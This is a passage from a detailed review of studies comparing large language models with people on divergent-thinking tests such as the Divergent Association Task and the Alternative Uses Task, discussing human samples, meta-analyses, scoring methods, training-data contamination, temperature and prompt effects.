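The researchers also compared the models with the top 50%, 25% and 10% of people. They drew 500 scores at random from each group and averaged them. All three averages were higher than any model's. On the same bell-curve assumption, the groups score about 5, 8 and 10.5 points above the human average, so GPT-4 came fairly close to the top 50% but was far below the top 10%. The groups were selected for high scores on this same test, which limits what the comparison can show about creative people. Jay Olson, who also co-wrote this study, told the university that "a big chunk of people" can outperform the models; for GPT-4 at its best setting,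 that share is 28%.

### Checking that the models follow the instructions

A model might score well on the DAT simply because any list of words it writes is varied. To test this, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also gave each model a control prompt, "make a list of 10 words", which didn't ask for different meanings. Every model scored significantly higher with the DAT instructions. Chen and Ding had found much the same with two control prompts, one for ten nouns and one for ten random nouns. Without further instructions, the models tended to list related words.

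The control shows that the models understood what the test asked for and changed their answers accordingly, but it doesn't show how they did so. The DAT has been public since 2021, so a model could have learned from its training data what a high-scoring list looks like. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out, because the companies do not disclose their training data.

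### The same words again and again

The words within each list were varied, but the models often repeated the same words across lists. "Ocean" appeared in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists. GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%, and "elephant" was also GPT-3.5's most common word. In the study's figures for people, the most common words were "car" (1.4%), "dog" (1.2%) and "tree" (1.0%).

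The human percentages are probably not on the same scale as the models'. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues describe all of them as the share of lists that contain a word. But in Hubert and colleagues' study, 151 people wrote "dog" 28 times, which would be about 19% of lists. If the 1.4% for "car" is instead a share of all the words people wrote, "car" would appear in about 14% of lists, much closer to Hubert and colleagues' figure. Even then, GPT-4-turbo repeated its most common word more than six times as often as people repeated theirs.

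Repetition also makes the averages less reliable than their narrow margins of error suggest. Five hundred sessions of GPT-4 produce many near-copies of a few lists, so the average depends heavily on a handful of words. A differently worded prompt could lead the model to repeat other words and shift the average by more than the margin of error.

### A study that found a tie

Dawei Wang, Difang Huang, Haipeng Shen and Brian Uzzi ran the other large comparison. In *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential* (2024), they reported that machines were no more creative on average than a diverse sample of people. *Nature Human Behaviour* accepted the study in 2025 and published it in 2026 as *Human versus Machine Creativity*.

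The final version covers 9,198 people and 215,542 model answers and finds the two averages comparable, according to the abstract in *揭示人类与大语言模型发散性创造力的本质差异与协作潜力* (2025), a notice from Huang's institute in Beijing, the Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science. A shorter notice from the institute a month earlier, *人类与大语言模型发散性创造力的大规模比较研究* (2025), gives the number of models as nine and puts people slightly ahead. In *Beating the Bot* (2026), an article in the University of Hong Kong's magazine HKU Bulletin, Wang and Shen give an average of about 79 for both. Any human lead must therefore be very small.

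People's scores varied much more than the models'. They ranged from about 35 to 95, while the models' ranged from about 70 to 85. People were far more likely to score very low or very high, and the best of them consistently outscored the strongest models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek. People also used a wider vocabulary. In random samples of 1,000 words from each group, there were 577 different words from people and 181 from the models.

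Shen told the magazine that the tie made sense in hindsight, because language models learn from human writing and so should score the same as people on average. This explanation is not convincing, because all the models in these studies learned from human writing, yet their scores range from far below the human average to well above it. A model also answers the DAT by picking likely words given the instructions, not by averaging what different people would say, and the resulting list can score higher or lower than a typical person's.

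### Playing the genius, and inventing answers

Wang and colleagues also tried to raise the models' scores by telling them to take the test as a famous creative figure, such as Leonardo da Vinci, Marie Curie or Steve Jobs, or as a member of a particular demographic group. In the 2024 version of the paper, scores fell significantly, to below both the models' ordinary scores and those of people. The final abstract reports more cautiously that such prompts did not reliably raise scores and often produced patterns that contradict those found among people.

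Wang and colleagues do not explain this in their summaries. One possible explanation is that a model told to answer as da Vinci leans towards words people associate with him, such as painting, anatomy and flight. The role may make the answer more colourful, but words that share a theme score low on the DAT.

The researchers also told the models repeatedly to think more creatively, which led to what the 2024 abstract calls "fake solutions" that could mislead an unsuspecting user. Since the answers on the DAT are single nouns, a fake solution is presumably an invented word or one that breaks the rules. An invented word is unrelated to the others only because it has no meaning. Raising the temperature had a similar effect in the final version, where the output eventually turned into nonsense.

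### Why the two large studies disagree

The two studies' findings are closer than their headlines suggest. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues emphasise the best models, while Wang and colleagues emphasise the average across models. In the first study's main comparison, most of the nine models scored below people and GPT-4 scored above them, so pooling the models would not have shown a clear advantage for them either.

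The answer depends heavily on which models are tested. In February 2025, Haase and colleagues ran 14 models 100 times each on the DAT and ranked every list against 8,907 people from Olson and colleagues' original study. Seven models averaged above the 50th percentile and seven below it. Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and Grok beta beat more than 80% of people, while GPT-4o beat 43%, o3-mini 36% and a small version of DeepSeek R1 23%. The average over all 14 models was the 60th percentile. Testing only the seven best would have given an average near the 79th percentile, and testing only the seven worst would have given about the 41st.

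Haase and colleagues scored 1,389 lists, and 894 of them beat the average person. Llama 3.3 was the only model that beat the average person with all 100 of its lists.

The human samples also differ, which makes the disagreement more puzzling. If a score of 85.6 beat only 72% of Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' volunteers, the typical volunteer scored about 82, compared with 79 in Wang and colleagues' study and 77 in Hubert and colleagues'. People who seek out a creativity test online may well be better at it than people recruited for pay. GPT-4 still outscored Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' stronger volunteers, but its lead was about half the 7.6 points it had in Hubert and colleagues' study. The stronger sample also made it harder for the models to beat the top half of people.

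The wording of the prompt can change a model's score by a similar amount, sometimes enough to decide whether it beats the average person. Haase and colleagues ran each model with two prompts that were identical except that one named the Divergent Association Task. Naming the test raised the models' average from the 53rd percentile to the 60th. Claude 3.5 rose from the 49th to the 78th, while the small DeepSeek model did worse. Other studies used different wording. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues repeated the original rules without naming the test, and Chen and Ding asked for nouns "as irrelevant from each other as possible".

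Researchers also have to decide how to treat answers that break the rules. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, lower-scoring models also tended to fail more often to give a usable list. Excluding these failures is reasonable, but it makes weak models look better because their averages then cover only the attempts that worked. The choice matters little for the strongest models, which rarely fail.

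Invented words could instead raise a model's score under a looser filter, because an odd string of letters that happens to have a vector could be rated as distant from the other words. Under the standard rules, a model can invent up to three words without lowering its score, because the spare words replace them, but it gains nothing by doing so. The looser filter matters most for Wang and colleagues' experiments with models pushed to be more creative, and probably much less for answers to the ordinary instructions.

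Of these four differences, the choice of models probably explains the most, followed by the prompt. The choice of models alone can shift the average model score from clearly below people's to clearly above it. The difference in human samples should have brought the two results closer together.

### The newest comparison

Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (October 2026) found the same split in a study that includes more recent models, *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*. They gave the DAT 700 times each to 35 models from ten families, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their human benchmark was 26,585 people from 159 countries or regions, who averaged 80.9 with a standard deviation of 6.6.

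Zhuo and colleagues mainly studied how scores change with a model's size, measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. They fitted an equation with one term for size and one for each family, which can also be used to calculate each family's average score. Kimi 2.6, for example, has 1 trillion parameters, or 1,000 billion, and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3, so its average score is 72.85 + 1.52 × 3 + 6.05, or about 83.5. The table gives the results for the other families, rounded to whole points. The calculation assumes that the models within a family gave about equal numbers of valid answers. The table leaves out Pythia, a family of very small models that scored far lower.

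| Family | Models tested | Approximate average DAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 1 | 83 |
| Mistral | 4 | 82 |
| Llama | 2 | 81 |
| ERNIE | 2 | 81 |
| *People* | *26,585 people* | *81* |
| Claude | 2 | 79 |
| GLM | 3 | 78 |
| OpenAI's GPT models | 5 | 77 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 75 |
| Qwen | 11 | 70 |

Only Kimi and Mistral averaged at least a point above people. OpenAI's five models averaged about four points below people, even though their predecessor GPT-4 had ranked first in 2023. Family averages hide differences between individual models, and Qwen's is low partly because several of its models are tiny. Zhuo and colleagues scored all ten words instead of the first seven valid ones, and acknowledge that they did not check whether every answer was a meaningful word. Any invented words they missed would probably have raised the models' scores.

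## Why do the studies disagree about the average person?

Studies comparing language models with the average person use different tasks, models, volunteers and scoring methods, and each of these choices can change whether the models or the people score higher. Domanti and colleagues attribute the contradictory findings largely to such differences. Two teams each averaged the results of many studies and found no clear winner, but their averages cover much more than divergent thinking tests, on which the models usually score higher.

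### What the combined results show

*Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 115 effect sizes from 17 studies. AI had a small advantage that was not statistically significant. AI ideas seemed at first to be more original, but the difference disappeared once De Rooij and Biskjaer adjusted for a few studies with very large effects. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not differ significantly from people either.

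The 17 studies appeared between January 2022 and January 2025 and tested models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Claude, according to a news article based on an interview with the two researchers (Dolan, 2025, *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation*). The people in these studies included designers and other specialists, students, and paid online workers, so a tie with this mixed group is weak evidence about the average person.

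Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, searched for studies up to 2 May 2025 and found 21 that compared AI with people working alone. Together, these studies included 4,582 people and 100 comparisons. The average Hedges' g was −0.05, where a negative number favours people, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.16. But the results varied widely between comparisons. Even after allowing for sampling error, the effects had a standard deviation of about 1.04. If they follow a bell curve, one side leads by a g of 1 or more in about a third of comparisons.

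The table shows how the result changes when Holzner and colleagues look at one model, task or group of people at a time. Positive numbers mean AI did better.

| Comparisons included | Hedges' g | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.87 |
| AUT | 0.86 | 0.36 to 1.35 |
| Consequences Task | 1.22 | 0.02 to 2.42 |
| Creative writing | −0.72 | −1.01 to −0.42 |
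| People without special expertise | 0.92 | 0.20 to 1.63 |
| People with an academic background | −0.22 | −0.45 to 0.00 |

AI clearly leads on the AUT and trails on creative writing, so the overall tie depends on how many studies of each kind there happened to be. Of the 127 effect sizes in the full review, which also covers people working with AI, 48 come from creative writing, 25 from creative problem solving and only 12 from the AUT. Twelve of the 100 comparisons come from one study of short texts that included several early open models, such as Alpaca, Dolly and Koala, which probably lower AI's writing result.

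Another study, by Sun and colleagues, supplies 52 of the 100 comparisons. Holzner and colleagues found that the average barely moved when they removed comparisons one at a time, but this doesn't show how much the Sun study as a whole affects the average, because its other 51 comparisons stay in. All 52 draw on the same 467 people, so they are not independent, and the true margin of error is probably wider than the published one.

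Researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, especially those from small studies, so meta-analysts check whether the spread of small-study results is lopsided. Holzner and colleagues found that it was and applied a standard correction, which adds hypothetical results until the spread is symmetrical. It added 24 results that favoured AI and moved the average from −0.05 to 0.36, a significant lead for AI. The correction deserves little weight, since researchers have had no obvious reason to hide results in which AI did well. The lopsidedness could just as easily come from mixing tasks that suit AI with tasks that don't. De Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign of missing studies in their smaller set.

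Huang and colleagues, who reviewed work published up to June 2026, present a much rosier picture for the models. They calculated g for four independent comparisons with average people, and the models led in all of them:

- 0.52 on the DAT, in Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study
- 0.70 for originality on the AUT, in Koivisto and Grassini's study
- 0.74 for flexibility on the shapes task, in Grassini and Koivisto's study
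- 2.61 for originality on the AUT, in Hubert and colleagues' study

A g of 2.61 would put the average GPT-4 session above more than 99% of people, if scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. Huang and colleagues did not average the four figures, because the tasks and scoring methods differ too much.

This is consistent with Holzner and colleagues' results, because all four comparisons use divergent thinking tests. The choice of model also matters, because the DAT figure is for GPT-4, the only one of nine models in that comparison to beat the average person. Most of the others would therefore have given a negative g.

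None of these analyses provides much evidence about current models. Although Huang and colleagues searched for papers up to the middle of 2026, the studies they found mostly tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 2. Holzner and colleagues' set includes the slightly newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-4 is still its most common model.

### How many ideas each side gives

People who take the AUT typically write a few ideas per object, while a chatbot writes as many as the prompt allows. Before Koivisto and Grassini adjusted their prompts, GPT-3.5 always gave ten ideas and GPT-4 gave seven or eight, according to *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* (Carolus, Koch and Feng, 2025). The people in that study typically gave three.

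A difference in the number of ideas matters most when researchers score each participant's best idea. Suppose a person and a model are equally creative, so that each idea from either has a 10% chance of being rated 4 and is otherwise rated 2. The expected average rating is 2.2 for both, however many ideas they write, but the expected rating of the best idea rises with the number of ideas.

| Ideas on the list | Average rating | Chance of at least one 4 | Expected rating of the best idea |
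|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 27% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 65% | 3.3 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 88% | 3.8 |

If the person gives three ideas and the model gives ten, the model appears to lead by 0.8 points on best ideas, even though they are equally creative.

Researchers can even out the number of ideas in two ways. They can ask the model for as many ideas as people gave, or they can let it write without a limit and then discard ideas until the lists are the same length.

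The result of trimming depends on which ideas the researchers discard. If they keep three of the model's ten ideas at random, its expected best rating in the example falls to 2.5, the same as the person's. If they keep the best three, its best rating stays at 3.3 and its average rises from 2.2 to about 2.7, so the model appears to lead on both measures.

Even trimming a list at random may not be equivalent to asking for fewer ideas. A model that writes ten uses for a rope has to avoid repeating itself, which may push it towards uses it would not have reached in a list of three. Huang and colleagues similarly note that trimming does not equalise how widely each side has searched.

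Huang and colleagues suggest that this could help explain the large gap between the two AUT results. According to them, Koivisto and Grassini matched in advance and found a moderate lead of 0.70, while Hubert and colleagues trimmed afterwards and found a lead of 2.61. They add that the two studies differ in other ways, so the contrast can't prove the point.

The studies may not differ in how they handled the number of ideas. Hubert and colleagues describe asking each GPT-4 session for as many ideas as its paired person had given, which matches the counts in advance. If that description is right, something else must account for most of the gap in results. The length of each idea is a likely candidate, since only Koivisto and Grassini limited it.

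Part of the gap may also come from dividing GPT-4's lead by the combined spread of both groups' scores. Measured in standard deviations of people's scores alone, the lead was at most about 1.8.

Unequal numbers of ideas can also lower a model's score, because longer lists tend to have lower average ratings. A study that lets the model write long lists may underestimate its creativity by reporting only averages, or overestimate it by reporting only the best ideas.

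Moon and colleagues used one of the strictest forms of matching. They paired each of their 481 human lists with a GPT-5-mini list that gave the same number of uses for the same object. They also treated each list as a single unit, so one person's seven ideas didn't count as seven independent results. But they mainly studied how wide a range the ideas cover, so their study doesn't show whether the model still leads on average originality when the lists are the same length.

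### How researchers test the people

Koivisto and Grassini told people that quality mattered more than quantity and gave them 30 seconds per object, whereas most studies allow two or three minutes. Carolus and colleagues suspected that the short limit had held people back, because people need time to think and type, while a chatbot needs very little.

In January 2024 they recruited 100 native English speakers, aged 19 to 74, through Prolific. Everyone thought of uses for the same four objects as in Koivisto and Grassini's study. Half took the test as it was originally run. The other half had two minutes per object and were told that both quality and quantity mattered. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Copy.ai took both versions. Google's Bard gave no usable answers to the original prompt, so it took only the new version.

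With the original version, Carolus and colleagues found, as in 2023, that the chatbots beat people on both their average ideas and their best ones. With the new version, people's best ideas improved while the chatbots' did not, and the chatbots' lead on best ideas was no longer significant. This was true for both semantic distance and human ratings. The chatbots stayed ahead on average ideas in both versions.

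The original time limit and instructions probably lowered people's scores for their best ideas. On human ratings, the estimated gap in best ideas fell to about zero in the new version, and the change in the gap between the two versions was significant. That change matters because only 50 people took the new version, and a lead can stop being significant just because a study is too small to detect it.

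Carolus and colleagues made both changes at once, so it is harder to say which one helped. The extra time probably did, since an earlier meta-analysis that they cite found that longer time limits raise originality. Extra time also lets people write more ideas, and the best idea in a longer list tends to be better. Carolus and colleagues adjusted for this, but their method assumes that every extra idea adds the same amount. In the example above, the first few extra ideas add the most, so the adjustment may not have removed the whole effect.

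The human ratings in this study are also not very reliable. Each answer was rated by two of three student assistants, whose training was a short slideshow. Their agreement index was only 0.41 overall, with 0.48 on people's answers and 0.30 on the chatbots'. But semantic distance, which doesn't depend on human raters, showed the same pattern.

In the replication, how the average person compared with chatbots depended on whether typical ideas or best ideas were compared. With a two-minute limit, the chatbots' typical ideas were still more original than the typical person's. But a typical person could come up with one idea as good as a chatbot's best, at least for the chatbots of early 2024.

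#### Effort and pay

Paid participants may not try very hard. Carolus and colleagues paid £2.70 for the original version and £4.50 for the longer one, and acknowledge that some people may have done the minimum needed to get paid. Low effort would lower human scores in most of the studies described so far, because Koivisto and Grassini, Haase and Hanel, and Hubert and colleagues all used online participants. Boredom doesn't affect language models in the same way, although they sometimes give answers that look lazy.

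Sun and colleagues, whose study supplies half of Holzner and colleagues' comparisons, avoided this problem. Their 467 participants in China did the creativity tasks as part of a high-stakes admission assessment for a master's degree, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study challenges belief that AI can't handle creative tasks*, so they had a strong reason to do their best. Five trained judges rated their answers and those of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The paper's title calls the models' creativity "comparable to humans", a more modest result than many studies of paid volunteers have produced.

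Effort may also help explain why, in Holzner and colleagues' analysis, AI beat people without special expertise by 0.92 but slightly trailed people with an academic background. Holzner and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise, but Sun and colleagues' applicants make up a large part of the academic group, so it could equally reflect how hard those applicants were trying. The categories are also rough. For example, the academic group includes Haase and Hanel's 100 working Americans, who were recruited through Prolific.

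Nobody seems to have tested the effect of effort directly. In a simple experiment, researchers could randomly assign people to two groups, give both the same AUT, pay one group a bonus for original ideas, and compare both groups with the same model. Without such an experiment, we know that effort could matter but not how much.

#### Borrowed averages

Some researchers compare a model with published human scores instead of testing people themselves. *Comparative evaluation of OpenAI O1 and human performance in higher order cognition*, which evaluates o1-preview, takes its human AUT score from 68 university students in an earlier study. Trained experts had rated the students' originality at 1.74 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5.

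That number is low compared with other studies that used the same scale. Domanti and colleagues' students averaged about 2.0, Haase and Hanel's participants about 2.3, and Koivisto and Grassini's about 2.5. Some of the difference may come from the people and the objects, but raters also vary in how generous they are. The four averages span about 0.7 points, which is more than the chatbots' 0.44-point lead over the average person in Koivisto and Grassini's study. So when a model is compared with a human average from another study, its lead could come entirely from a change of raters.

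### How the scoring can favour one side

Semantic distance and human ratings can give opposite results for the same answers. The clearest example is Grassini and Koivisto's test with ambiguous shapes, for which Huang and colleagues calculated both results. GPT-4's two interpretations of each shape were further apart in meaning than people's (g = 0.74), but human raters judged people's interpretations to be more creative (g = −1.31).

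The two methods measure somewhat different things, and neither is wrong. Flexibility is the distance between a person's two ideas, while the raters judged how creative each idea was. A study that used only semantic distance, as Hubert and colleagues' did, might well have found a smaller lead, or none, with human raters.

#### Longer answers

Automatic scorers that learn from human ratings should in principle avoid this problem, but they seem to reward detail. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, describe earlier work by Tang and colleagues, who used the scorer OCSAI to compare people working in pairs with people working with ChatGPT. OCSAI rated the ChatGPT group's ideas as more original, but human raters did not. Much of the difference disappeared once Tang and colleagues accounted for answer length.

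Domanti and colleagues rescored the 4,813 answers from their comparison of students with GPT-4o, which two human raters had already scored. They used OCSAI; CLAUS, a similar tool trained on more than 136,000 rated answers in 12 languages; and GPT-4o itself, which received the same instructions as the human raters.

They then cut every answer down to its core idea and had the three automatic scorers rate the answers again. In another study, for example, a model suggested turning a shoe into a portable Zen garden and described the sand, the pebbles and a small rake made of toothpicks. Cutting that answer in the same way would leave only "Portable Zen Garden".

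Domanti and colleagues report separate scores for the more creative and less creative halves of the students. The table uses the midpoint of the two scores as an estimate for the average student. Each scorer uses the scale differently, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Scorer | Text | GPT-4o's answers | Average student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Full answer | 1.99 | 2.04 |
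| OCSAI | Full answer | 2.87 | 2.66 |
| OCSAI | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.63 |
| CLAUS | Full answer | 3.31 | 3.03 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o as judge | Full answer | 3.49 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o as judge | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.41 |

All three automatic scorers put GPT-4o ahead on the full answers, but the human raters did not. GPT-4o gave its own answers by far the largest lead, about 0.8 points. After the cut, its scores for those answers fell by 1.43 points, which put the average student ahead. CLAUS went from a clear lead for GPT-4o to a tie, while OCSAI still had GPT-4o slightly ahead. Domanti and colleagues mention that Arora and colleagues (2025) also found that OCSAI still scored models higher after a similar cut, using answers from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0.

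Domanti and colleagues emphasise that, after the cut, the more creative half of the students scored highest with every scorer. But they formed the halves separately for each scorer, using that scorer's own ratings, which gives the upper half a built-in advantage. With OCSAI, its lead over GPT-4o was also not quite significant. The drop in the model's scores is better evidence of a bias towards detail.

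But shortening the answers is not clearly fairer. Elaboration is one of the four qualities that creativity tests traditionally measure, and the toothpick rake is arguably part of what makes the Zen garden amusing. Scoring only the core idea may miss some originality. The human raters never saw the shortened answers, so we don't know whether detail influenced them too.

The two human raters agreed closely, but they gave 94% of all the answers a 2. Raters who give nearly every answer the same score will find little difference between any two groups, which may partly explain why GPT-4o and the students nearly tied.

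OCSAI's scores correlated at 0.59 with human ratings of the students' answers, but the correlation fell to 0.28 when Domanti and colleagues included GPT-4o's answers. OCSAI was trained on answers written by people, so it may misjudge a chatbot's wordier style. Most validation studies check how well a scorer performs on human answers, which does not show that it can fairly compare people with machines.

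#### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use an ordinary chatbot to score answers, without further training it on rated ones. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined how these chatbots judge creativity, starting from 26 standards that earlier research had found people use to judge whether an idea is creative. These include how new, useful and enjoyable the idea is, and its context, such as a well-known brand or the approval of others.

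Lyu and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, how important each standard was. On average, the models treated 17 of the 26 as important, though GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast each used 20, Claude used 12 and Gemini 11. The models agreed with people most on novelty, gave usefulness a smaller role and largely ignored the surrounding context.

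A model's stated standards may not match how it rates ideas, so the researchers also had the models rate 1,103 ideas by 293 people for solving workplace problems and saving water. The models' average ratings correlated at 0.50 with those of three trained human raters. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 for Claude and Gemini to 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini, and models with broader standards tended to match the human ratings more closely.

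In a third experiment, Lyu and colleagues added a sentence about brand, popularity or fashion to descriptions of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. This raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 points on average but barely changed the models' ratings.

These tasks differ from the AUT, where a use for a brick has no brand or market. A judge that concentrates on novelty may therefore do better on the AUT than on business ideas. It may also favour a model that sacrifices usefulness for strangeness. Lyu and colleagues can't tell whether the judges would prefer machine-written ideas, because people wrote all the ideas in the second experiment. Domanti and colleagues' results suggest that some would, at least when the ideas are very detailed.

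The choice of judge can change the result of a close comparison. GPT-4o scored about the same as the average student when people rated the answers, but far higher when GPT-4o rated the same answers.

### Whether the models have already seen the test

Researchers have published instructions, scoring guides and many sample answers for the AUT and the Torrance Tests, and much of this material is on the internet, where companies collect their training data. A model that gives an unusual use for a rope may therefore be repeating a student's answer from decades ago. Stevenson and colleagues saw signs of this with GPT-3 in 2022. Carolus and colleagues think it highly likely that the training data include people's earlier answers to the AUT.

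Huang and colleagues propose grading the risk:

- It is low if researchers wrote the test items after the model's training data ends and the developer has documented that data.
- It is moderate if the developer has documented the data but the items are older.
- It is high if the developer has not disclosed the data.

For open models with documented training data, researchers can also run tests that estimate from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a given text. For closed models such as GPT-4, outsiders generally can't show that the model hasn't seen it. Under this scheme, nearly all the well-known AUT results are high risk. Huang and colleagues treat both AUT figures, 0.70 and 2.61, as upper limits on the models' true lead.

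Contamination probably explains less of the disagreement between studies than the other causes. Most of the studies use similar household objects, so contamination should help the models in nearly all of them. It also can't fully explain the models' success, since GPT-3 scored lower than students on the AUT even though its training data apparently included creativity tests. It may still account for some differences between models. Newer models may have been trained on more published AUT answers than older ones, which would look like an improvement in creativity.

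Carolus and colleagues' second experiment shows how hard it is to tell memory from ability. They gave people and chatbots 30 convergent thinking items from an existing collection, each with a single correct answer, such as the word that links flake, mobile and cone (snow). People solved 13.2 on average and GPT-4 solved 24.2, with almost no variation across its ten sessions. GPT-4 could have got such steady results by memorising the answers or by being good at linking words. Bard solved only 3.9, though Google had presumably also trained it on large amounts of web text, so such training does not guarantee a high score.

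Huang and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans before running an experiment, test models on items written after the training data ends, generate new items by computer where possible, and keep a shared list of items known to be in training data. Testing models on new items does the most to rule out memorised answers.

To test whether models rely on memorised answers, researchers would have to give both people and models the old and the new objects and compare the model's lead on each. Testing only the new object wouldn't be enough, because it may be harder or easier for everyone. Suppose a model leads people by 0.5 points on a brick but by only 0.1 on a new object. Familiarity with the brick would then be a likely reason for most of its lead. If the lead stayed at 0.5, memorised answers would be an unlikely explanation. The DAT is harder to test this way because it has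 no objects to replace, so researchers would have to change the task itself.

None of the AUT or DAT comparisons described so far used items written after a model's training data ended. Huang and colleagues describe replications with such items as still pending. The closest substitutes are the Torrance Tests and the shapes task, whose items are mostly not public. GPT-4 still did very well on the Torrance Tests and led on flexibility in the shapes task. These results make it unlikely that memorised answers explain all of GPT-4's high scores, but the shapes task is quite different from the AUT, and the Torrance study tested only 24 students.

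New items also wouldn't remove a subtler form of familiarity. De Rooij and Biskjaer suggested to Dolan that a model asked for a creative idea will produce the "most likely creative idea", one resembling ideas that people have often called creative. A model can't have memorised uses for an object invented last month, but it could still have learned from thousands of older answers that raters like ideas such as turning a household object into a tiny garden.

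## Do settings, prompts, size or newer releases raise a model's score?

Changing the settings or prompt, or using a larger or newer model, can raise the score, but none of these does so reliably. Raising the temperature produces more unusual words, until many of the answers are invalid. Some prompts help nearly every model, while others help one model and hurt another. Larger models score higher up to roughly 100 billion parameters, after which scores seem to stop improving. Newer releases sometimes score well below the models they replaced.

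### Temperature

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues ran GPT-4, their best model on the DAT, at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, collecting 500 lists at each setting. Its average score rose with temperature, reaching 85.6 at 1.5, which beat 72% of people. At low temperatures the same few words, such as "microscope" and "elephant", appeared in many of the lists, but GPT-4 repeated itself less as the temperature rose. Since the best scores came with the least repetition, GPT-4's high average does not depend on repeating one good list.

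Chen and Ding got a different result for GPT-4 in 2023. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 increased the other models' scores but not GPT-4's. The gains were limited, and higher temperatures also made scores less stable and led to more invalid answers. They concluded that GPT-4's most likely words were already good, so extra randomness didn't improve its score.

The two results are consistent if raising the temperature helps only when a model's most likely list is mediocre. GPT-4's most likely list scored 89.1 with Chen and Ding's prompt, higher than the 85.6 that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues got at their best setting with a different prompt. Raising the temperature from there would mostly produce worse lists.

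A made-up example shows why raising the temperature eventually hurts performance. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model gives its most likely noun a probability of 60% and each of 39 other good nouns 1%. The remaining 1% is spread evenly over 10,000 unsuitable tokens, such as verbs, word fragments and stray symbols. The table shows how these shares change with temperature. The last column gives the chance that a list of ten words contains the seven valid ones that the DAT needs, if the model picks each word independently.

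| Temperature | Favourite noun | Other good nouns | Unsuitable tokens | Chance of a usable list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 51% | 28% | 69% |
| 2.0 | 5% | 27% | 68% | 2% |

As the temperature rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the model picks its most likely noun less often, and its lists become more varied. But a higher temperature raises the probability of the least likely tokens by the largest factor. Each unsuitable token is very unlikely, but there are 10,000 of them, and at a temperature of 2 together they get most of the probability. GPT-4 still did well at 1.5, so it presumably gives unsuitable tokens a much lower probability than the model in this example does.

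A model's average score at a high temperature understates how much its output has degraded, because the average covers only the lists that still had seven valid words.

Chen and Ding point out that original words and nonsense are both improbable, so a setting that favours improbable words makes both more likely. Top-p sampling partly solves this by limiting the model to the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 90%. In the example, at a temperature of 1, this would remove all the unsuitable tokens but also nine of the good nouns. *DiffSampling* (2025) describes the DAT as a useful test of such methods because a good method has to exclude unsuitable words without narrowing the choice too much. When Chen and Ding used top-p sampling at a temperature of 0.7, the models other than GPT-4 scored much higher than with greedy search, but also produced some very poor lists.

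*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) similarly found that the range of meaning within a conversation between models was generally widest at medium temperatures and narrower at both extremes.

### Prompts

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also tested whether strategy hints at the end of the DAT instructions would help GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The hints told the models to rely on varying etymology (the origins of words), a thesaurus, or opposite meanings. Varying etymology worked best and beat the plain instructions for both models. The thesaurus hint raised GPT-4's score but made little difference for GPT-3.5. Asking for opposites lowered the scores, as one would expect, since the test treats opposites as close in meaning.

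Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues don't explain why etymology helps. One possibility is that words with different origins tend to belong to different parts of life. "Sheep" is Germanic, "algebra" comes from Arabic and "tsunami" from Japanese. A model that looks for words with different origins may change topics sooner than one that only tries to avoid related words.

Models score higher on the AUT when the prompt allows strange ideas. Haase and colleagues gave 14 models two versions of the task, one for practical, feasible uses and one in which uses could be silly or strange as long as they were creative. The average rose from the 63rd percentile of human scores on the first version to the 71st on the second. All 14 models improved, although Mistral's gain was not statistically significant. GPT-4o rose from the 61st percentile to the 78th, which moved it from 12th place to first.

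The effect of a prompt can also differ greatly between models. Naming the Divergent Association Task (DAT) in the prompt raised the average DAT score, but the gains were uneven. Grok 2 rose from the 58th percentile to the 74th, while GPT-4.5 showed no significant difference. Comparing models with a single prompt therefore partly measures how well that prompt suits each of them. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of creativity tests that includes the DAT, advises checking the prompt before using the results.

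#### Generating first and choosing later

*Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that splits the AUT into two steps. First, the model is given only the object and lists candidate uses. Then it is shown that list, told to be creative, and chooses from the candidates. The idea is that a model told to be creative from the start rejects odd ideas before writing them down.

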